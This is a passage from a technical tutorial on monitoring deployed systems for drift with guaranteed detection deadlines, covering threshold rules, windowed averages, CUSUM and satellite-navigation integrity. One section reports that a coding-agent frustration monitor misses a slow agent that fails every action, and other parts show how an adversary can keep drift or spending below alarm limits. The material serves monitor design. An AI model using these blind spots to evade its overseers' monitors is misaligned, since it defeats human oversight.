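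Many sensors have no strict maximum error. If the thermometer's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, a margin of 1 °C is five standard deviations, and about one reading in 3.5 million is too low by more than the margin. The guarantee is then probabilistic, but it does not depend on how fast the temperature drifts.

### Why the rate needs a justified cap

The alarm rule works for drift of any speed, but the chosen limit gives warning before the hazard only if the drift is slow enough. If the tank can jump from 80 to 105 °C between two readings, the alarm still sounds within its time bound, but only after the tank has reached the hazardous temperature.

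The best caps come from a mechanism that limits how fast the quantity can change. A heater's power and the mass of the liquid it heats set a maximum warming rate, provided no chemical reaction adds heat. In the spending example, a payment provider can enforce the cap by refusing to process more than $10 a minute.

A cap taken from past records is much weaker. Suppose the temperature has not risen faster than 2 °C a minute on any of the last 365 days. If the days are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a faster rise on any given day is still 0.8%, or about three such days a year. The record also provides little evidence about faults that have never occurred, and none about what an adversary who has read the limit would do.

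With countable quantities, the operator can often avoid the latency by checking the limit before each action. A program that has spent $995 of $1,000 can refuse a purchase of $10, so the total never passes the limit. This requires one shared counter, because if ten copies of the program each read $995 at the same moment and each spend $5, the total reaches $1,045.

### Delay in observations and delay in clock time

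Drift detection theory counts delay in observations, but hazards usually develop in clock time. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a delay of 60 samples is two months if samples arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second.

The conversion is simple for a sensor with a fixed rate but harder for a software agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, because the time between actions varies widely. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tests how this variation affects monitors. The main monitor combines signs of trouble in a coding agent's actions into a score called frustration, which decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raises an alarm when the score is at least 0.7.

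Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging sessions and varied only the time between the agent's actions, from 0 to 600 seconds. With gaps of up to one second, the score rose above 0.7 in every session and stayed above it, so the alarm was almost constant. With 60-second gaps, the score passed 0.7 in only one session, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more, it never did.

A simpler monitor that Modgil built for comparison shows why. It adds 0.15 for each failed action and has the same half-life. If every action fails and the gap is g seconds, the score levels off at

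0.15 / (1 − 2^(−g/150)).

This is below 0.7 for any gap longer than about 52 seconds, so a slow agent could fail at every action without causing an alarm. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, five failures in a row are enough to cause one. The monitor is a direct threshold rule, and its guarantee about the score holds, but the score is a poor measure of how much trouble the agent is in.

Modgil also ran a CUSUM that adds 0.9 for a failure, subtracts 0.1 for a success and alarms at 1, so two failures in a row trigger it. Its formula does not include time, so it raised the same alarms at every gap. Its delay in clock time still varies, because the second failure follows the first after about 1.5 seconds in a fast session and after ten minutes if a person has to approve each action.

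Modgil timed 65 gaps in five sessions with a small model to find out which gaps occur in practice. The median was 1.53 seconds and the longest was nearly 16 seconds. That puts this agent in the range of constant alarms, but the sample is small. In a corrected version of the paper, Modgil limits the claim to the setup measured.

For a direct threshold rule, the sampling interval in the guarantee is the longest possible gap between readings. If the program checks the total only after each action, one action that hangs for an hour delays the check by an hour. An operator who needs a detection deadline of minutes has to check the total on a timer that runs independently of the agent.

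### How safety standards state the deadline

Safety engineers first determine how much time is available, then require the protection to act within it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, calls the available time the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, by the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. A note adds that the system should respond quickly enough "under worst case conditions". In the definition that Analog Devices quotes from IEC 61508, the period ends slightly earlier, when the protective action must be complete. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* reports that this edition of the process-industry standard also added a definition of the term.

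ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Its counterpart is the fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The guideline from ISO (2018) lists this interval among the standard's key concepts. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* also lists a term for the sampling interval, the diagnostic test interval, which is the time between two runs of a safety mechanism's online test.

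These deadlines start at the failure, whereas a direct threshold rule's bound starts at the crossing. In the tank example, if the heater control fails at 70 °C and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, it reaches 88 °C, the limit plus the sensor error, after 9 minutes. It reaches 100 °C after 15 minutes, which is the process safety time. The 6 minutes between these two points are the latency budget.

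Engineers design for the fastest failure because slower ones leave more time to respond. A statistical drift detector, however, takes longest to detect the slowest drift, so testing it only on the fastest failure would miss the cases with the longest delay.

### Objections to fixed limits

Fixed limits can alarm late. A chart of the trend could reveal a worn bearing months before its temperature reaches the limit, when a repair is still cheap. Adding a second, lower limit for maintenance helps but produces more alarms. If the operator has used the latency budget to set the main limit, its alarm may come long after the drift began but still in time to prevent the hazard.

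The objection is stronger when harm accumulates below the limit. A program with a daily limit of $100 can spend $99 every day, or about $36,000 a year, without triggering an alarm. A second direct limit, on the yearly total, would catch this, but the operator has to think of it in advance, and an adversary gets a new allowance each time the total resets.

Harm can also spread over many variables. Fifty programs with a limit of $100 each can spend $5,000 together. Separate limits work even less well when measurements are noisy, and Pollak and Krieger show that a separate Shewhart chart for each variable is not optimal. For example, suppose the means of 100 independent sensors all rise by 1σ, and false alarms must be kept to one per million rounds of readings. Each separate chart then needs a limit of about 5.6σ, and the first alarm takes about 5,000 rounds on average. The sum of the 100 readings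 shifts by ten of its own standard deviations, so a limit on the sum almost certainly triggers an alarm in the first round.

The sum works because all the means move in the same direction. If half of them rose and half fell by the same amount, the sum's mean would not change. Pollak and Krieger's generalised chart combines the variables optimally for an immediate alarm, but the operator needs some idea of how the variables might change together.

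A limit on the wrong variable is also useless. For example, a cap on spending does not stop a program from deleting files. Drift detectors have the same weakness, but a detector that monitors the whole distribution of the data depends less on the operator's guess about which quantity will change.

Operators are most tempted to choose a convenient variable when the right one arrives late. Solozobov tested substitutes for missing fraud labels on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. Together, the substitutes detected every drift that changed the distribution of the inputs, but missed the one that changed only the inputs' relation to fraud. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this kind of drift by making their payments look like everyone else's. A limit on the inputs would raise no alarm, so the operator has to wait for the labels and include that wait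 in the latency budget.

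## Statistical monitors that can meet a deadline

The operator can read a tank's temperature directly but can only estimate the classifier's mean error score. A monitor that uses such an estimate can still have a latency bound if the operator sets a smallest deviation that must be caught, leaves a tolerance gap between it and the largest acceptable deviation, and accepts a small probability of missing the deadline.

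### A limit on the average of recent scores

Suppose the operator accepts any mean up to 0.42 (0.2σ above the original mean of 0.40) but has to catch any mean of 0.45 or more (0.5σ above the original). After each prediction, the monitor averages the last m scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches a fixed limit. The operator allows a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶ per check and a miss probability of 10⁻³.

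The average of m independent scores has a standard error of σ/√m. To keep false alarms rare when the mean is 0.42, the limit must lie at least 4.7534 standard errors above 0.42. To keep misses rare when the mean is 0.45, it must lie at least 3.0902 standard errors below 0.45. Both margins have to fit into the gap of 0.3σ, so

m ≥ ((4.7534 + 3.0902)/0.3)² ≈ 683.6.

The window therefore needs 684 scores, and the limit is 0.438.

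If the mean drifts up along any path, reaches 0.45 and stays at or above it, then after 684 scores, counting the one at the crossing, the window contains only scores drawn while the mean was at least 0.45. Their average falls short of the limit with a probability of at most 0.001. The alarm therefore comes no more than 683 observations after the crossing with a probability of at least 0.999, regardless of the speed of the drift.

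The window length depends on the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it:

| Largest acceptable mean | Smallest mean to catch | Gap | Window | At one prediction a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.5σ | 247 | 4 hours |
| 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.3σ | 684 | 11 hours |
| 0.435 | 0.45 | 0.15σ | 2,735 | 1.9 days |
| 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.1σ | 6,153 | 4.3 days |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 0.01σ | 615,230 | 1.2 years |

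A stricter miss probability lengthens the window much less. Reducing the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million increases the window from 684 to 1,005 scores.

The operator's original deadline of 50 observations requires a gap of 1.11σ. Even if the operator tolerates no rise above 0.40, a window of 50 can maintain these error probabilities only for rises to at least about 0.51.

### Conditions on the promise

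The operator states both limits as absolute scores, so the design requires σ but no estimate of the original mean. If the operator knows only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a window of 22,368 scores, or more than two weeks of predictions.

Dependence between scores also lengthens the window. If adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long average triples, and the window needs about 2,050 scores.

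Detection also requires the mean to stay high. If it rises to 0.45 for 300 predictions and then returns to 0.40, the expected window average never exceeds 0.422, and the monitor probably won't raise an alarm. An adversary could repeat this pattern every 684 predictions. The monitor still limits the damage, because it catches any window in which the mean averages 0.45 or more. To avoid likely detection, an adversary has to keep the extra error below 34 per 684 predictions.

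### Detection within a window

The theory behind this design uses the probability of an alarm within a set number of observations instead of the average delay, and counts any later alarm as a miss. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, give the example of an alarm that comes after a threat has hit its target, when it is too late to help.

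They also explain why a long mean time to false alarm, γ, is not enough. A rule that raises no alarm for the first 100,000 observations has a γ above 100,000, even if a false alarm is nearly certain immediately afterward. They therefore limit the probability of a false alarm in the next m observations, given that none has occurred so far. If this probability never exceeds α, then γ is at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α. With m = 684 and α = 0.001, that is about 683,000 observations. A large γ ensures a low probability in return only for rules whose false alarms come at a nearly constant rate, as CUSUM's do.

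The moving-average limit is a case of the finite moving average test, which adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last m observations and compares the sum with a threshold. For a Gaussian shift in the mean, this amounts to averaging the scores. The related window-limited CUSUM considers every starting point within the last m observations and uses the largest sum from a starting point to the present. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017) report in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* that for a Gaussian shift, the best version of the window-limited CUSUM is the finite moving average test.

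They prove two bounds for the moving average. Let S be the sum over one full window and h the threshold.

- The probability of a false alarm during any N checks is at most 1 − P∞(S < h)^N.
- The probability of missing a deadline of m observations is at most P₁(S < h), where P₁ means that the whole window comes from after the change.

The first bound would be exact if the checks were independent, but neighbouring windows share most of their scores. If one sum stays below the threshold, the next is more likely to do so too, so a long run without an alarm is more likely than it would be with independent checks. The second bound holds because the first window containing only changed observations shares no scores with any window that ended before the change.

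If the operator's mean stays at 0.42 for a year, the chance of a false alarm is at most 41% by the first bound. A standard approximation for overlapping windows gives only about 2%, or a γ of roughly 30 million. If the mean stays at 0.40, the limit is ten standard errors away and false alarms practically never happen.

The choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose the mean jumps from 0.42 to 0.45, and a CUSUM tuned to this jump has the same γ of 30 million as the moving average. In the continuous model, the CUSUM alarms after about 290 observations on average, compared with roughly 400 for the moving average. But the CUSUM misses the deadline in about 0.5% of cases, five times as often as the moving average.

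### The best test for a given window

For years, nobody knew the best rule for a fixed window of more than one observation. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem very difficult and solves a variant in which the window's length is random, with a constant chance of ending at each observation. The optimal rule for this variant is a CUSUM that multiplies its likelihood ratio by a constant slightly below one at every step.

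In the simulations, the false-alarm probability was 0.001 per 20 observations. For a shift of 2σ and a window with an average length of ten observations, the optimal rule succeeded 61% of the time and the moving average 50%. For a shift of 1.2σ, the success rates were 35% and 31%. When the duration was fixed, the moving average did better than the modified CUSUM. The moving average is also practical because, for Gaussian data, its form does not depend on the size of the shift. The low success rates show that even the optimal rule will usually miss a shift when the window is too short for the shift's size.

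In September 2026, Tajer and Heydari solved the fixed-window problem exactly, but only for an average over possible onsets. The average gives more weight to onsets the detector is likely to reach without a false alarm. For the worst onset, their result is only an upper limit on the success probability, unless the window is a single observation.

They compared four rules on a jump of 1σ with a window of two observations, taking the lowest success rate over five onsets:

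| Rule | γ near 20 | γ near 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal on average | 46% | 19% |
| Shewhart chart | 45% | 18% |
| CUSUM | 43% | 10% |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | not reported | 2% |

Computing the exact optimal rule is practical only for windows of two or three observations. With windows that short, the rule performs almost no better than the much simpler Shewhart chart.

Tajer and Heydari prove that a constant threshold is enough when γ is large and the window is longer than log γ / D by a fixed proportion. The success probability then approaches one even for the worst onset. For the operator's gap of 0.3σ, D is 0.045, so log γ / D is about 307 observations when γ = 10⁶. The window of 684 is more than twice as long, which leaves a margin for noise. The theorem assumes known distributions and an abrupt change.

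The moving average in the operator's design also leaves little room for improvement. Any detector with a γ of 30 million needs at least about 580 observations to guarantee the same miss probability, by the argument that converts γ into a false-alarm probability for a window.

### Satellite navigation

Satellite-navigation engineers already work with deadlines of this kind. A receiver used to land an aircraft or guide a vehicle must warn its user promptly when its position may be wrong, a capability called integrity. The time-to-alert is the maximum time allowed for the warning. The integrity risk is the probability that a dangerous fault is present and no alarm comes within that time.

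Egea-Roca and colleagues apply the moving average to multipath, the reflection of signals off buildings and other obstacles. In their example, the receiver measures signal strength once a second and the time-to-alert is six seconds, so the window has six observations. The permitted false-alarm probability is 1% per minute, and the permitted integrity risk is 1%.

When the monitors are set to detect a 7-decibel drop in signal strength and the actual drop is 10 decibels, the bound on the integrity risk is about 0.1% for the moving average and 1.3% for the CUSUM tests. The receiver can use the moving average, but has to declare the CUSUM monitors unavailable because it cannot guarantee that they meet the risk requirement. The difference is partly due to looser proofs for CUSUM, although the moving average also missed fewer changes in simulations.

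The 0.1% figure assumes that the actual size of the drop is known. For a drop of exactly 7 decibels, the same formula gives an integrity risk of about 1.0% for the moving average, just above the limit. Egea-Roca and colleagues find a larger effect for a different measurement, where the bound falls from 1.7% to 0.27% when they use the actual change instead of the smallest one. Nobody knows the actual change in advance during operation, so the relevant bound is the one for the smallest change.

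The operator can borrow the idea of availability, meaning whether the monitor can currently guarantee detection by the deadline. If the scores become noisier and σ rises from 0.10 to 0.15, a window of 684 no longer provides that guarantee. The monitor should then report this, because an absence of alarms would be misleading.

### Latency over a long horizon

The moving average limits false alarms per check. The stricter requirement described earlier limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It can also apply to a set period of operation, called the horizon.

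Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, combine this requirement with a deadline. Let T be the number of observations in the horizon. They define latency as the smallest d for which

P(alarm at least d observations after onset n) ≤ δ_D, for every onset n up to T − d,

while the probability of a false alarm by time T is at most δ_F.

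A CUSUM with a constant threshold meets the false-alarm requirement if the operator knows T in advance. Otherwise, the operator lets the threshold rise with time, setting it to log(ζ(r)nʳ/δ_F) at observation n, where r is a constant greater than 1 and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + …. The proof divides δ_F among all possible onsets, much as the betting detector described earlier divides its stake, and assigns δ_F/(ζ(r)jʳ) to an onset at observation j.

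The rising threshold makes late changes the hardest to detect.

For a Gaussian shift, their upper bound on the latency simplifies to

(√a + √(a + b))² / D,

where a = log(1/δ_D) and b is the threshold at time T. With r = 2 and both error probabilities at 1%, the bounds are:

| Horizon at one prediction a minute | Rise from 0.40 to 0.50 | Rise from 0.42 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 | 1,324 |
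| 1 year | 133 | 1,477 |
| 10 years | 146 | 1,614 |

The latency grows with the logarithm of the horizon, so ten times as many observations add only about 13 to the bound for the larger rise. Not knowing the horizon raises the bound more. If the end date is known to be one year away, a constant threshold lowers that bound from 133 to 95.

Huang and Veeravalli also prove a lower bound that grows in the same way, but for the rise to 0.50 over a year it is only about 18 observations. In their simulations, the latency was much closer to the upper bound.

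The theorems assume an abrupt change, but for Gaussian scores the upper bound also covers gradual drift if the operator tunes CUSUM to the two edges of the gap, 0.42 and 0.45. A mean below 0.42 only makes false alarms less likely. Once the mean passes 0.45, each score provides at least as much evidence on average as it would at 0.45. The bounds in the last column therefore hold from the time the mean crosses 0.45, provided it doesn't fall back below that value.

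The second paper, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025), presents a detector that works without known distributions. It compares the average before each possible onset with the average after it. The detector needs an initial period without change to estimate the mean before the change, and the required length of that period depends on the smallest change to be detected.

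For a shift of 1σ over one year, with the same error probabilities, Huang and Veeravalli's formula gives a latency of at most 1,461 observations after a quiet period of the same length. For a shift of 0.5σ, the latency bound and the quiet period both rise to 5,843 observations. Huang and Veeravalli acknowledge that these bounds are far above the simulated latencies. An operator also has to specify the smallest shift to be detected before choosing the length of the quiet period.

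### Testing whether the risk exceeds a limit

In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed sequential tests for whether a deployed model's risk (its average loss per prediction) exceeds a limit. Such a test does not respond to changes in the data that leave the risk acceptable, so it avoids many of the nuisance alarms that a general drift detector raises.

The betting method described earlier can provide such a test if the gambler bets that the mean score is above 0.42. If the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however the mean varies, as long as it stays below 0.42.

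The test controls false alarms but not delay, because a single gambler loses money throughout a quiet period. If the gambler stakes 80% of their wealth each time and the mean is 0.40 for 10,000 predictions, the test takes roughly another 15,500 predictions to raise an alarm after the mean rises to 0.45.

A test of the average risk since release has a similar problem. If the mean risk is 0.40 over the first 100,000 predictions and then rises to 0.45, the overall average takes another 66,667 predictions to reach 0.42.

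Starting a new gambler at every observation solves the delay problem, but the guarantee then limits only how often false alarms occur on average. The table shows what each method controls. Every entry under delay requires the operator to specify the smallest deviation they want to catch.

| Monitor | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average of the last m scores | Probability per check | Probability of missing the deadline |
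| CUSUM with a constant threshold | Mean time to false alarm | Average delay |
| CUSUM with a rising threshold | Probability of ever raising one | Probability of missing a deadline that grows with the logarithm of the horizon |
| One bet, placed at release | Probability of ever raising one | No limit over all onsets |
| A new bet at every observation | Mean time to false alarm | Average delay |

### Late labels

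All these monitors count labelled cases. If every label arrives 30 days late, the moving average's deadline becomes 30 days plus 683 observations, and no statistical method can shorten the 30 days. If the operator labels only a tenth of the cases, chosen at random, the window of 684 labels covers about 6,840 predictions, and the deadline becomes ten times as long.

A constant wait for labels doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but the guarantee can fail if the wait depends on whether the prediction was right. Suppose customers report wrong answers within a day, but right answers count as confirmed only after 30 days without a complaint. Nearly all the newest labels are then for wrong answers, and a monitor that uses labels as they arrive will raise a false alarm.

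The operator can prevent this by holding back every case until its 30 days have passed. This moves the deadline but keeps the average fair. Wrong answers that nobody ever reports still make the estimated risk too low, however long the operator waits.

### Four monitors for one classifier

The operator can now use each monitor for a different purpose. Suppose true labels arrive immediately and, as in the earlier example, the contract requires a human to take over at the 61st error in a batch of 100.

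| Part | Rule | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threshold | Count wrong answers and alarm at the 61st in a batch | An alarm at that answer, plus processing time, without exception |
| Windowed limit | Alarm when the last 684 scores average at least 0.438 | An alarm within 683 observations of a lasting crossing of 0.45, with a probability of at least 0.999 |
| Drift detector | CUSUM with a fixed reference of 0.40, tuned to a rise of 0.1σ | One false alarm per million observations on average, and an average delay of about 1,500 after a jump to 0.41 |
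| Scheduled check | Review the scores and test the monitors every 30 days | A review by a known date, whatever the data look like |

The first two alarms should trigger an automatic response, because the operator has defined both conditions as unacceptable. The drift detector should only prompt an investigation, because it can correctly detect a rise to 0.41, which the operator has decided to tolerate.

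On a ramp that raises the mean by 0.00001 per prediction, the drift detector typically alarms by about observation 1,800, when the mean is 0.418. The windowed limit typically alarms near observation 4,000. The mean crosses 0.45 at observation 5,000, so the deadline is observation 5,683. The drift detector gives the operator more than two days' warning before the crossing, but only the windowed limit has a guarantee for that deadline.

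The scheduled check can detect smaller deviations because it uses more data. A month contains 43,200 scores, enough to distinguish a mean of 0.404 from 0.40 with the same error probabilities as the windowed limit. The deadline is 60 days, because a rise that starts just after one check fills only part of that month's average. Scheduled retraining similarly limits the wait for a new model.

The check should also test the alarms. The operator can give the monitors a recorded series with a mean well above 0.45 and a batch with 61 wrong answers, and confirm that both alarms sound. Otherwise a broken label feed could leave the classifier unmonitored for months.

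If the mean rises to 0.419 and stays there, the windowed limit will almost certainly not trigger an alarm, as the operator intended. The drift detector will probably detect the rise within a few hundred predictions, but if the operator takes no action, about 10,000 units of extra error will accumulate in a year. If that total matters, the operator needs a separate limit on accumulated error.
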